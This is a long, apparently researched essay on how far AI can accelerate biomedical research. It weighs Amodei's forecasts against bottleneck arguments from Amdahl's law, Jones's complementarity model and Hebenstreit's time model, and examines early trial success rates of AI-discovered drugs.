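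Human genetics already shows that r can rise without many more candidates. Projects are about twice as likely to succeed when human genetics supports their target, and the evidence is strongest where a fault in a single gene causes a disease much like the one the drug should treat. Drug Target Review, a trade magazine, credits Vertex and Regeneron with choosing diseases of this kind. The method has helped much less with mood disorders, where the genetics are less clear.

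To go further, a model would need examples that pair an early measurement with what later happened to patients. These are scarce for reasons that more computing can't fix. Companies give people only the candidates that passed earlier tests, so a model can't learn which rejections were mistakes. Each drug also gives only one overall result per disease. Telling a test with r = 0.5 from one with r = 0.7 takes a sample in the hundreds, and for many diseases companies haven't tried that many drugs in people. Large biological datasets don't solve this on their own. Koller notes that collections of hundreds of millions of single cells cover relatively few disturbances in relatively few types of cell.

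The most useful records would include failed trials as well as successes, with measurements of how much drug reached the target in each patient. Without those measurements, researchers can't tell whether a trial failed because the target was wrong or because the dose was too low. The records would also need samples or scans from before and after treatment, and follow-up long enough to see whether patients got better.

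Collecting such data is slow even on a small scale. A US government programme called Fast-MAS tested a drug for anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things, in about 90 people. An earlier brain-imaging study had shown that the drug reached its target. The researchers scanned the participants while they anticipated winning or losing money, and found that the drug brought the response of one brain region closer to normal than a placebo did. The results helped persuade other companies to invest, but Scannell and colleagues describe the project as "anything but fast", partly because many hospitals had to produce comparable scans. Only a larger trial could show whether the change in the scans accompanied relief from depression.

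This work is also hard to fund. A company can patent a molecule and keep most of the profit, but a better test soon helps its competitors. In March 2022 the ten largest contract research companies were worth about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drugmakers. Scannell and colleagues take this as a sign that investors expect to make far more money from new molecules than from evaluating them. They suggest that drugmakers share the cost, and Shaywitz suggests that public funders and disease foundations contribute too. Once somebody has paid for the data, however, many projects can use the resulting model, so drug development for a disease that gained a good predictor could move as quickly as it did for hepatitis C after the replicon.

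## The view that general agents would clear the bottlenecks

Advocates of general agents want AI systems, as well as scientists, to find and shorten the slowest step in research. They argue that only a system that can plan experiments, get them run and invent new methods will speed up science as a whole.

The best-known version of the case is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and previously worked on ways of measuring proteins and recording from nerve cells. The essay is about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Such a system could use a computer as a person does, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. His forecasts start from the day such a system exists, which in 2024 he thought could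 be as early as 2026. His later essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition.

### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would solve everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei similarly asks how much faster a task goes with more or better thinking if nothing else changes. He names five things that can keep these marginal returns to intelligence low.

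| Limit | Amodei's examples | What he thinks could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the result of the last | Methods that answer in a dish what now takes a live animal |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Faster construction of a bigger particle accelerator |
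| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, very far ahead | Little in general, but in biology better tools for measuring and altering cells |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Better-run trials, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

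Most of his case depends on the last column. He expects the limits to be severe at first and then to ease over the years as AI systems find ways around them, although some will never go away. He thinks AI will probably learn to improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because an even smarter system would face the same slow cell experiments and missing data.

### Why Amodei wants a virtual biologist

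Amodei wants AI to act as a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, including designing experiments, inventing ways to measure things, and directing people or robots much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Biologists who doubt AI often say that it can analyse their data but can't produce more or better data, and he thinks they have the wrong kind of system in mind.

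Before scientists had replicons for studying hepatitis C, for example, a data-analysis tool would have had little to analyse, but a virtual biologist could have worked on inventing them. Replicons are the kind of invention Amodei hopes for.

He thinks inventions of this kind drive most of biology. By his estimate there is about one major discovery a year, and together these account for more than half of all progress. Most are techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR T therapy. He believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, and gives four reasons:

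- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects often started small, as afterthoughts, so money alone doesn't explain them.
- Many don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

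These reasons are suggestive, but each has another possible explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory and more funding for the next. Part of that 25-year delay was a wait for experiments, because biologists didn't show that CRISPR works as an immune system until 2007, when they infected bacteria with viruses. Amodei also mentions that mRNA vaccines were delayed for years because other scientists wouldn't support the work, but cleverer researchers might not have fixed that shortage of money and trust.

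### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei forecasts a tenfold rate of discovery, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. Some experiments have to follow one another, and several rounds that each last a year would fit in a decade but not in one year.

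The tenfold figure covers only the major discoveries, so the forecast holds only if the rest of biology keeps up. If major discoveries bring half of all progress, the other half continues at its old speed, and the two are added together, progress would be 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). The gain would be smaller if the discoveries were of no use until the slower work was done. Amodei answers that everything else "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, a claim that Charles Jones has since tested in an economic model.

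Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. There is a standard rule of thumb for the size of a trial that compares two groups:

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which won approval in nine months and in his view should have needed about two. He assumes that future drugs could take about a year from start to finish, and that better animal and cell models would reduce the number of failed attempts.

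The vaccines are a favourable example, because a pandemic produces enough infections within months to show whether a vaccine works. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would need fewer participants if the drug were very effective, but researchers would still have to wait for people in the untreated group to fall ill. Amodei accepts a version of this point for ageing, saying that if a treatment doubled the human lifespan, people might not know it within the ten years.

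He has since repeated the forecast several times. In September 2026 he gave five to ten years for AI to help cure most diseases, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. On 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*. The date is consistent with his 2024 essay, which put its list of cures 7 to 12 years away if powerful AI came early. But the essay included exceptions that he left out of this statement. He expected some rare cancers to persist and thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. If cancer and Alzheimer's trials follow people for five or six years,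 as Javorsky says, the decisive ones would have to start by about 2030 to meet his forecast.

Drug company executives were unconvinced by Amodei's forecast. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (Kalinic) quotes Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, calling randomised proof in humans "the long pole in the tent". Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex, said his company had tested about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Leiden's evidence concerns existing tools, while Amodei's forecast assumes a system that can do all of a biologist's work, so both could be right. Drugmakers and AI companies also both have a financial incentive to persuade investors.

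Amodei was more careful after the listing. "At this point, all we have are early results," he said, as quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* He added that experiments and trials would still take time, even though AI could speed them up substantially. Anthropic has meanwhile set up its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), and has started programmes for rare muscular dystrophies, which it describes in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). Its researchers acknowledge in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most AI discoveries so far have come in fields such as mathematics, where results can be checked quickly.

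### When thinking stops being scarce

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory asks what would hold science back if AI did nearly every computer-based task better, faster and more cheaply than people. He finds early signs of such a world. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, though he notes that the measurements are preliminary and that more work doesn't directly mean more progress.

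Mathematics and some parts of computer science have gone furthest, because a computer can both propose an answer and check it. One long-running puzzle is to find the largest network in which every point has a limited number of links and can reach any other point in a limited number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best answers for 126 versions. They entered 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of the versions. DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the surge, since older record-keeping was incomplete.

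For the rest of science he expects a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses, software and analysis become easy to produce. The scarce resources would then be the choice of questions, access to the physical world, the work of deciding which claims the evidence supports, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision. In his hypothetical example, agents searching for a material that can survive an extreme environment propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme picks six to synthesise, and only two fit into the instrument's schedule.

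DeBardeleben considers the objection to his argument that capable agents should also make choosing and checking easier, because both involve reasoning. He partly accepts this, but writes that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model", and somebody still has to use instrument time to make it. He expects laboratories where agents control the instruments to help most with standard samples and procedures, and much less where scientists depend on large facilities or unrepeatable observations.

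DeBardeleben's starting premise about AI is roughly as optimistic as Amodei's, but he expects experiments to keep limiting the pace of science. They disagree mainly about how much the supply of experiments can grow. DeBardeleben writes mostly about how to share existing instruments, whereas Amodei expects agents to invent better ones.

### Agents that buy experiments

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a market to deal with the same shortage, in which AI agents and human researchers would trade ideas, data and laboratory time. They expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it stays high.

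Suppose an agent thinks of a new catalyst. It records a coded fingerprint of the idea on a public ledger to prove it had the idea first. Other agents then bet on whether the catalyst will work, and the price of the bets serves as an estimate of its chances. If the estimate is favourable, a laboratory buys part of the rights and runs the experiment. This could be an automated laboratory or a contract research organisation, a company that runs experiments for others. If the catalyst works, a contract automatically pays a share to whoever owns the idea.

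Agents could also bid for laboratory time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctioning whole bundles of resources, so that an agent doesn't win an hour on an instrument and then fail to get the chemicals it needs. They also propose paying laboratories to share failed experiments so that others don't repeat them, although this could tempt people to run meaningless experiments for the fees. Because a ledger can't show whether a laboratory did the work, they suggest using instruments that sign their own raw data.

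A simple form of this buying already exists. According to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026), Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that Anthropic acquired in July 2026, used Anthropic's Claude model to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories, and some of them received instructions with errors.

A market like this could save a lot of wasted laboratory time, but it wouldn't make any single experiment shorter. Tomašev and colleagues say that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time" and that trials depend on a limited supply of volunteers. Better AI could worsen the shortage, because treatments for ever narrower groups of patients would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit. Ethics rules allow doctors to assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are genuinely unsure which is better, so agents can't run endless experiments on patients as a website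 does on its visitors.

Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that current agents can make deep conceptual leaps, and think they do better at combining known ideas. This matters for Amodei's forecast, which depends on major inventions. But Amodei thinks hundreds more discoveries could come from connecting existing knowledge, as happened with CRISPR. If he is right, agents could make many of them by combining known ideas.

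### The experiments needed to avoid experiments

The main objection to Amodei is that working around a limit takes experiments, which are also slow. Niko McCarty, of the science publisher Asimov Press, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty hopes for a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments. But building one requires much better data from real cells, and scientists can't yet reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*.

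Collecting the data is slow and expensive. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which most experiments in molecular biology require, takes up to a week. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. Robots may not solve this soon, because experiments go wrong in ways nobody planned for. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction.

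Amodei's essay contains most of a reply. He agrees that experiments have a minimum length and that scientists must repeat them a certain number of times. But many projects can run side by side, and a cleverer researcher learns more from each round. A new method has to be invented only once. McCarty himself suggests growing DNA in *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*, or copying it without living cells at all. If an agent needed 50 week-long rounds to perfect such a method, the work would take about a year. The method could then save a day or two on each such experiment in every laboratory that adopted it.

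The reply is weaker for slow diseases. Before a blood test could replace five years of follow-up, scientists would have to check its results against patients' five-year outcomes. If a hospital has kept blood samples from an old trial, agents could start checking the test immediately. Otherwise, researchers would have to recruit patients and wait five years, which they could do only once or twice in a decade.

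## How much abundant intelligence can speed research when other inputs are scarce

Amodei and his critics agree that some steps of research will stay slow for a while, however well AI can think. They disagree about how much those steps will hold back the rest of research, which is partly a question of arithmetic.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain in Blekhman's example to just under 5%, comes from computer engineering. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of the work on a project S times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/S years, so

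speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, that part takes f/S of the project's original time. As S grows, f/S approaches zero, and the speed-up of the whole project approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f) but never exceeds it. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* gives an example in which AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, but the whole project goes only about 1.65 times as fast.

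Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, supposes that AI could address about 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, because mathematicians need little more than a whiteboard and can check some proofs by computer in milliseconds. Under Amdahl's law, that would allow at most a tenfold speed-up. He puts the share at 30% for commercial aviation, where companies must still build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace their fleets, which limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Both percentages are guesses. He concedes that the shares could change as AI improves, but the law treats them as fixed. It also ignores the possibility that a laboratory saves money on one task and spends it on another.

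### Jones's model of research

A fuller account comes from Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, who has written about AI and growth with Charles Jones, the economist mentioned earlier. He treats research as a large number of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. The output r of each task is the productivity of whoever does it, multiplied by the hours of labour or machine time that go in. Progress then depends on an average of all the outputs:

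rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ measures complementarity, meaning how far one task can stand in for another, and determines what kind of average this is. For example, one task might have an output of 1 and another an output of a million.

| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | about 500,000 |
| 0 | Geometric | 1,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic | just under 2 |
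| Minus infinity | Smallest value | 1 |

When θ = 1, strong performance on one task makes up for weak performance on the other. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the weaker task matters most. In *AI in Research & Development*, a 2026 talk at the San Francisco Fed, he gives the example of a rocket that has a thousand parts but can't fly because it has no engine.

In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, at fixed prices, to get the fastest progress. "Machines" means AI and everything else that isn't labour, such as microscopes, centrifuges and buildings. Labour takes about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones sets the machine share, s, at one-third.

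For small improvements the result is simple. If machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by s per cent, or about a third of 1%. This puts a number on what Amodei called the marginal returns to intelligence. The number falls as machines get better, because the laboratory needs to spend less and less of its budget on them. For a large improvement, in which machine productivity rises by a factor λ, progress speeds up by

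η = (1 − (1 − λ^−b) × s)^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

With θ = −1, b is one-half, and the formula gives these values for s = 1/3:

| Machines become more productive by a factor of | Progress speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 2.23 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 |

The limit of 2.25 is the product of two 1.5-fold gains. Suppose the laboratory spends $3 million a year, $1 million of it on machines. When θ = −1, each group of tasks accounts for the same share of the delay as of the spending, so the machine tasks cause a third of the delay. Perfect machines remove that third, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law would give. Perfect machines also cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory can spend the spare $1 million on people, who then do 1.5 times as much work.

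Even this overstates what AI can do, because AI can't replace equipment such as a centrifuge. Jones therefore also considers a case in which AI does half of the machine tasks and the other half are unchanged. Unlimited intelligence then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44, the same as making every machine in the laboratory four times as productive.

He doesn't regard a gain of that size as trivial. Economy-wide productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If AI raised that to 2.6%, or 1.44 times as fast, he calculates that people would be 50 times richer in 150 years, rather than about 15 times richer at the old rate.

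### Why breadth beats depth

So far AI has only become better at tasks that machines already do. Jones also lets it take over tasks from people. If people keep a fraction ρ of the tasks they do now and machine intelligence is unlimited, progress can speed up by at most

(ρ × (1 − s))^(−1/b)

With θ = −1 and s = 1/3, the limit is 2.25 ÷ ρ². If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the limit is 4. If it takes over 90%, ρ is 0.1 and the limit is 225. The table adds cases with less capable machines, using Jones's assumption that machines initially do half of all research tasks.

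| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 100 times as productive | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 225 | No limit |

Handing more tasks to machines doesn't achieve much unless the machines also improve. Handing every task to machines no better than today's gives 2.25, the same as perfecting the machines without giving them any new tasks. But the gains from improving the machines soon run out. Once machines are 100 times as productive, perfecting them adds only another 10% if they take over no new tasks. The gains from handing over more tasks continue, and they grow as fewer tasks are left, because each task that people still do accounts for a growing share of the delay.

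Jones uses the model to calculate what a tenfold acceleration, the rate Amodei forecast for biology, would require. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over roughly half of all human research tasks before this became possible, however intelligent it was. If AI took over 60% of tasks, machines about 100 times as productive as now would be enough, and at 80%, about ten times as productive. If more than half of the work can't be done on a computer, even millions of geniuses in a data centre would not produce a tenfold acceleration.

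The larger limits in the table also require centrifuges and microscopes to become infinitely productive along with the AI, and Jones warns that this makes such figures harder to reach. If AI covers only half of the existing machine tasks, the limit for 90% automation falls from 225 to about 18 by the same arithmetic. With that same half covered, the limit would be 36 if AI took over every human task.

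The dispute over narrow and general AI centers on whether AI speeds research more by doing one step very well or by doing many steps. AlphaFold is an extreme case of the first. Jones says it is a huge achievement that will help drug designers but won't make cancer drug discovery ten times faster, because so many experimental steps remain after a protein's shape is known. A general agent would take over many more of those steps.

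Still, Jones's result depends on how many tasks machines take over, whether one system does them all or a hundred narrow tools do one each. People who think narrow tools are enough can therefore accept the model and reply that scientists will keep building tools for the slowest step. The case for general agents then also requires that many tasks be too varied, or have too little data, for anyone to build a narrow tool for each. General agents without robots also can't take over hands-on laboratory or clinical work. They might do the whole job in mathematics or software, where Jones expects enormous gains, but much less of it in drug development or particle physics.

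AI also has to do a task reliably before people can hand it over completely. Jones points out that 98% is an excellent mark in an exam, but an error in 2% of a rocket's parts can destroy the rocket. If people must check everything the AI does, checking becomes a new human task, and AI has taken over a smaller share of the work than it seems. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in comments that Jones cites, describes something similar in particle physics, where computers transformed some key tasks while people went on doing a large share of the important ones.

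### Where θ comes from

All of these numbers depend heavily on θ. The next table shows three of them for other values of θ, again with one-third of spending on machines.

| θ | Limit if AI takes over no new tasks | Limit if it takes over 90% | Share it must take over before tenfold is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 3,375 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 225 | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 | 58 | 68% |

Jones takes his central value for θ from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated a formula like his for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how the results of research varied with the people who did it. θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

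That study varied people, not machines. Jones notes the difference and says the same analytic principles apply, which is true of the statistics. But members of a team can often make up for one another's weaknesses, whereas a better protein model can't make up for a toxicity study that nobody ran. This suggests that θ between thinking and experiments may be lower than −1. On the other hand, if analysis takes very little time and effort, scientists may adapt over several years by designing experiments that yield far more data, which would bring θ closer to zero. A study of how people worked with past tools can't show how far this would go.

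Jones also offers two rules of thumb. If failure at one task ruins the whole project, θ must be zero or lower. If a huge improvement at an important task has not made progress explode, θ is probably near −1. For example, inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take an economist a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy a thousand times better. The example is persuasive evidence that θ is low, but it can't give a value because, as Jones admits, nobody has a measure of progress in economics. The questions may also have become harder over the same period.

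Jones's model includes a parameter, φ, for whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. When discoveries get harder to find, an AI surge brings a large gain at first and a smaller one later. The multiples above all measure the initial gain.

Bottlenecks also exist outside the research itself. Jones observes that a person's health depends on many organs, any of which can fail. Someone who no longer risks dying of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia. Even if AI made cancer research ten times as productive, lifespans would rise much more slowly unless AI did the same for research on most other major diseases.

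### Progress per dollar and progress per year

Jones's factor of 2.25 measures progress per dollar and doesn't mean that a project would finish in less than half the time. In his model, tasks have no order, and human tasks speed up as soon as the laboratory moves money to them from machines. In practice, doubling the budget for watching patients would not shorten a one-year follow-up to six months. The money would pay for more trials in parallel, and the first result would arrive no sooner.

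He also holds prices fixed, arguing that research is only about 3% of the economy and can't move wages much. That is reasonable for programmers or electricity, but if all laboratories got cheap intelligence at once, they would spend their savings on the same few things, such as skilled technicians, time on the best microscopes and patients with the right disease. If the supply of human work couldn't grow at all, the laboratory in the $3 million example would get only the first part of its gain, and the limit would fall from 2.25 to 1.5.

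For calendar time a simpler model is more useful. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, separate the time that AI could shorten from irreducible time:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + irreducible time

This applies Amdahl's law to time measured in months, allowing different acceleration factors for different kinds of work. To choose the factors, Hebenstreit and colleagues gathered 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either modest (below 3) or very large (above 10 for physical work and above 50 for cognitive work). They used a factor of 2 for current systems. For a future system that works with little human supervision, they assumed 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work.

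They then applied these to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, of which three are irreducible. With the most capable AI, the project takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project therefore shrinks from 36 months to 3.6, and the three months that can't be shortened go from a twelfth of the total to five-sixths. The project would take 12.2 months if AI could think at this level but couldn't speed up the laboratory work, and 27.4 months with laboratory automation of this quality but no better thinking. Breadth matters here too, since the full tenfold gain needs both.

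### What the example leaves out

Many of the large speedup factors describe throughput rather than latency, such as the gain from a robot that runs 16 samples at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a fair comparison must include the time for setting up the machines and checking what the AI proposes. Dividing a project's duration by a throughput factor is valid only if its experiments can run in parallel. Most of the researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed also thought the factor for laboratory work was too high.

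The 24 months of "cognitive" work include waits that AI may not be able to shorten. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a project into nine major tasks and count only running the experiments as physical. Ethics approval and publication therefore count as cognitive work, which the most capable AI makes 100 times faster. Yet the researchers also cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and of 199 days between a preprint (a paper put online before review) and its publication in a journal. If a project waits 50 days for approval and 199 for publication, and neither wait can shrink, the total is nearly 12 months and the speed-up falls from ten times to three.

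Part of that objection is about institutions, which could change their procedures. Publication delays also matter less than they seem to, because other scientists can read the preprint and continue their own work.

The assumption that only three months are irreducible has the greatest effect. Hebenstreit and colleagues say their speed-ups come mainly from computing and from high-throughput work in cells and test tubes, and that projects with much animal work would gain less. They don't calculate how much less. The table applies their formula and acceleration factors to two invented projects. One is a study in which mice must age for a year, and the other is a drug trial that follows patients for five years, which Javorsky says is typical for cancer and Alzheimer's trials. All times are in months.

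| | Original example | Ageing-mouse study | Trial with five-year follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Physical work that AI could speed up | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Irreducible time | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Total now | 36 | 36 | 84 |
| Total if AI doubles the speed of all other work | 19.5 | 24 | 72 |
| Total with the most capable AI | 3.6 | 12.4 | 60.6 |
| Greatest speed-up | 10 times | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |

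For the trial, even the most capable AI saves less than two years out of seven. Doubling the speed of everything except the follow-up achieves half of that saving. The inputs also favor AI, because they count the search for patients as physical work that could go 25 times faster. Other values for the cognitive and physical work change the total little, since the follow-up alone takes 60 months.

The formula can also understate how much AI speeds up research, because it assumes that AI shortens the steps of a project but never removes any. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that AI could replace experiments with simulations or choose experiments so well that scientists need fewer. Suppose the three irreducible months in their example were three rounds of a one-month cell experiment. If better predictions let scientists get the answer in one round, the project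 would take 1.6 months instead of 3.6, which saves far more time than any further increase in thinking speed could.

### How to measure θ

Jones suggests that researchers estimate θ directly by changing the inputs to some tasks and measuring the effect on the result. AI benchmarks already provide part of what they need. PaperBench breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded individually, and in 2025 the best AI system could do 21% of them. Such scores measure the share of the work AI can do, but not how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

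To find that out for drug discovery, a funder could give similar teams the same target and different resources. Some would get ten times as much AI, some ten times as many laboratory tests, some both, and the rest neither. The outcome should be something that matters, such as the number of molecules that pass an agreed set of animal tests. If thinking and testing carry equal weight, a tenfold increase in just one should raise output by a factor of about 3.2 when θ is 0, 1.8 when it is −1, and 1.15 when it is −5. Those differences are large enough to detect with a moderate number of teams. Results from the teams that got both would show whether output rises in proportion to the inputs, as Jones's formula requires.

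Company accounts could provide cheaper evidence about θ. In the model, when machines become cheaper or better at tasks they already do, their share of the research budget shrinks if θ is below zero and grows if it is above zero. At θ = −1, a tenfold fall in the cost of AI work should cut spending on machines, relative to spending on people, to about a third of what it was. But companies give AI new tasks at the same time, which pushes spending on machines up whatever θ is, so an economist would need records of which tasks the machines did each year.

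Either method would give a value of θ for the work it measured, but perhaps not for the whole path to a medicine. A team that designs and tests molecules every week can replace some tests with better predictions, but a company with a drug in Phase III cannot. Estimating θ from approved drugs would take a decade or more and yield few data points. Experiments on the early stages, combined with direct measurements of how long the later stages take, could give an answer much sooner.

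## Whether AI-discovered drugs fail less often in patients

If AI picks better targets or designs better molecules, AI-discovered drugs should fail less often in human trials than other drugs. Companies have now tested enough of them for researchers to start counting failures, but very few have finished Phase II, where most drugs fail.

### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count in 2024. They worked with the consulting firm BCG, whose own note on the study, by Meier, Markey and van Langen, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, describes it as an analysis of the pipelines of AI-native biotechs, meaning drug companies founded around AI as their main discovery method. The kidney-disease review *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises the results. The team went through the pipelines of more than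 100 such companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. To count as AI-discovered, a compound had to be one of the following:

- a small molecule discovered with AI
- a biological drug, such as an antibody, discovered with AI
- a vaccine discovered with AI
- an existing drug that AI had matched to a new disease
- a compound aimed at a target that AI had found, even if chemists designed the compound in the usual way

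Singhera and colleagues report that 67 of the 75 AI-discovered compounds were still in trials in 2023, so most had no final result. Of the 24 compounds with Phase I results, 21 succeeded, as did four of the ten with Phase II results.

With so few results, luck can change the observed success rate a lot. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard choice for small samples.

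| Phase | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Usual industry range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | 28–40% |

The whole Phase I interval lies above the industry range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain that result. The Phase II interval covers the entire industry range and extends well beyond it. If AI-discovered drugs succeeded 29% of the time, ten trials would produce four or more successes about one time in three. The result is also compatible with a large advantage. If the true rate were 60%, about twice the lower industry figure, ten trials would produce four or fewer successes about one time in six.

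The ten Phase II results are too few to show that AI has failed to help at that stage. Still, a common interpretation of these numbers is that AI makes good molecules, which Phase I mostly tests, but doesn't yet choose better targets, which Phase II tests. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer targets that chemists have found hard to hit, takes this view, which fits Koller's complaint that the industry makes good molecules for the wrong targets.

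### The same ten trials and a lower baseline

According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies to investors, reported in December 2025 that AI-native biotechs succeeded in 80–90% of Phase I trials, against 40–65% for the industry. In Phase II they succeeded in 40% of trials, against 29%. PitchBook noted that the companies had completed only ten trials.

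These figures match the 2024 count so closely that they probably come from it. The main difference is the industry average used for comparison. Jayatunga and colleagues judged a 40% success rate in Phase II to be in line with the rest of the industry, while PitchBook compared the same 40% with a lower average and found an advantage of eleven points. Both averages are defensible, since published Phase II rates vary with the years and drugs they cover, but PitchBook's more favorable finding does not reflect new patient data.

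PitchBook also suggested that the chance of reaching approval might rise from about 8% to 18%. Its figure is easy to reproduce by combining the AI rates for Phases I and II with Chancellor's industry rates for Phase III and regulatory review:

0.875 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.18

The interval for the Phase II success rate runs from 17% to 69%, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 30%, and at 7% AI would have made no difference.

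The calculation also depends heavily on Phase I. Combining the AI rate for Phase I with the ordinary 28% for Phase II already gives a 12% chance of approval. This is a real gain only if the extra drugs that pass Phase I are as good as the others. Chancellor found that companies that drop weak candidates in Phase I have lower success rates there. A small company with one or two drugs has more reason to continue with any drug that is safe, so its Phase I rate will look excellent, but some of the failures a bigger company would have had in Phase I will happen in Phase II instead.

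PYMNTS, a business news site, reported in 2026 that 45% of AI-native biotechs' drugs advanced from Phase II, against 29% across the industry, "based on limited clinical data". The increase from the earlier figure of 40% could reflect a single additional success, since four out of ten is 40% and five out of eleven is 45%.

IQVIA (2026) more fairly compared AI-enabled programmes at small biotechs with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. The AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years. That is lower than the rate in the 2024 count but still good, and it is harder to attribute to the habits of small companies.

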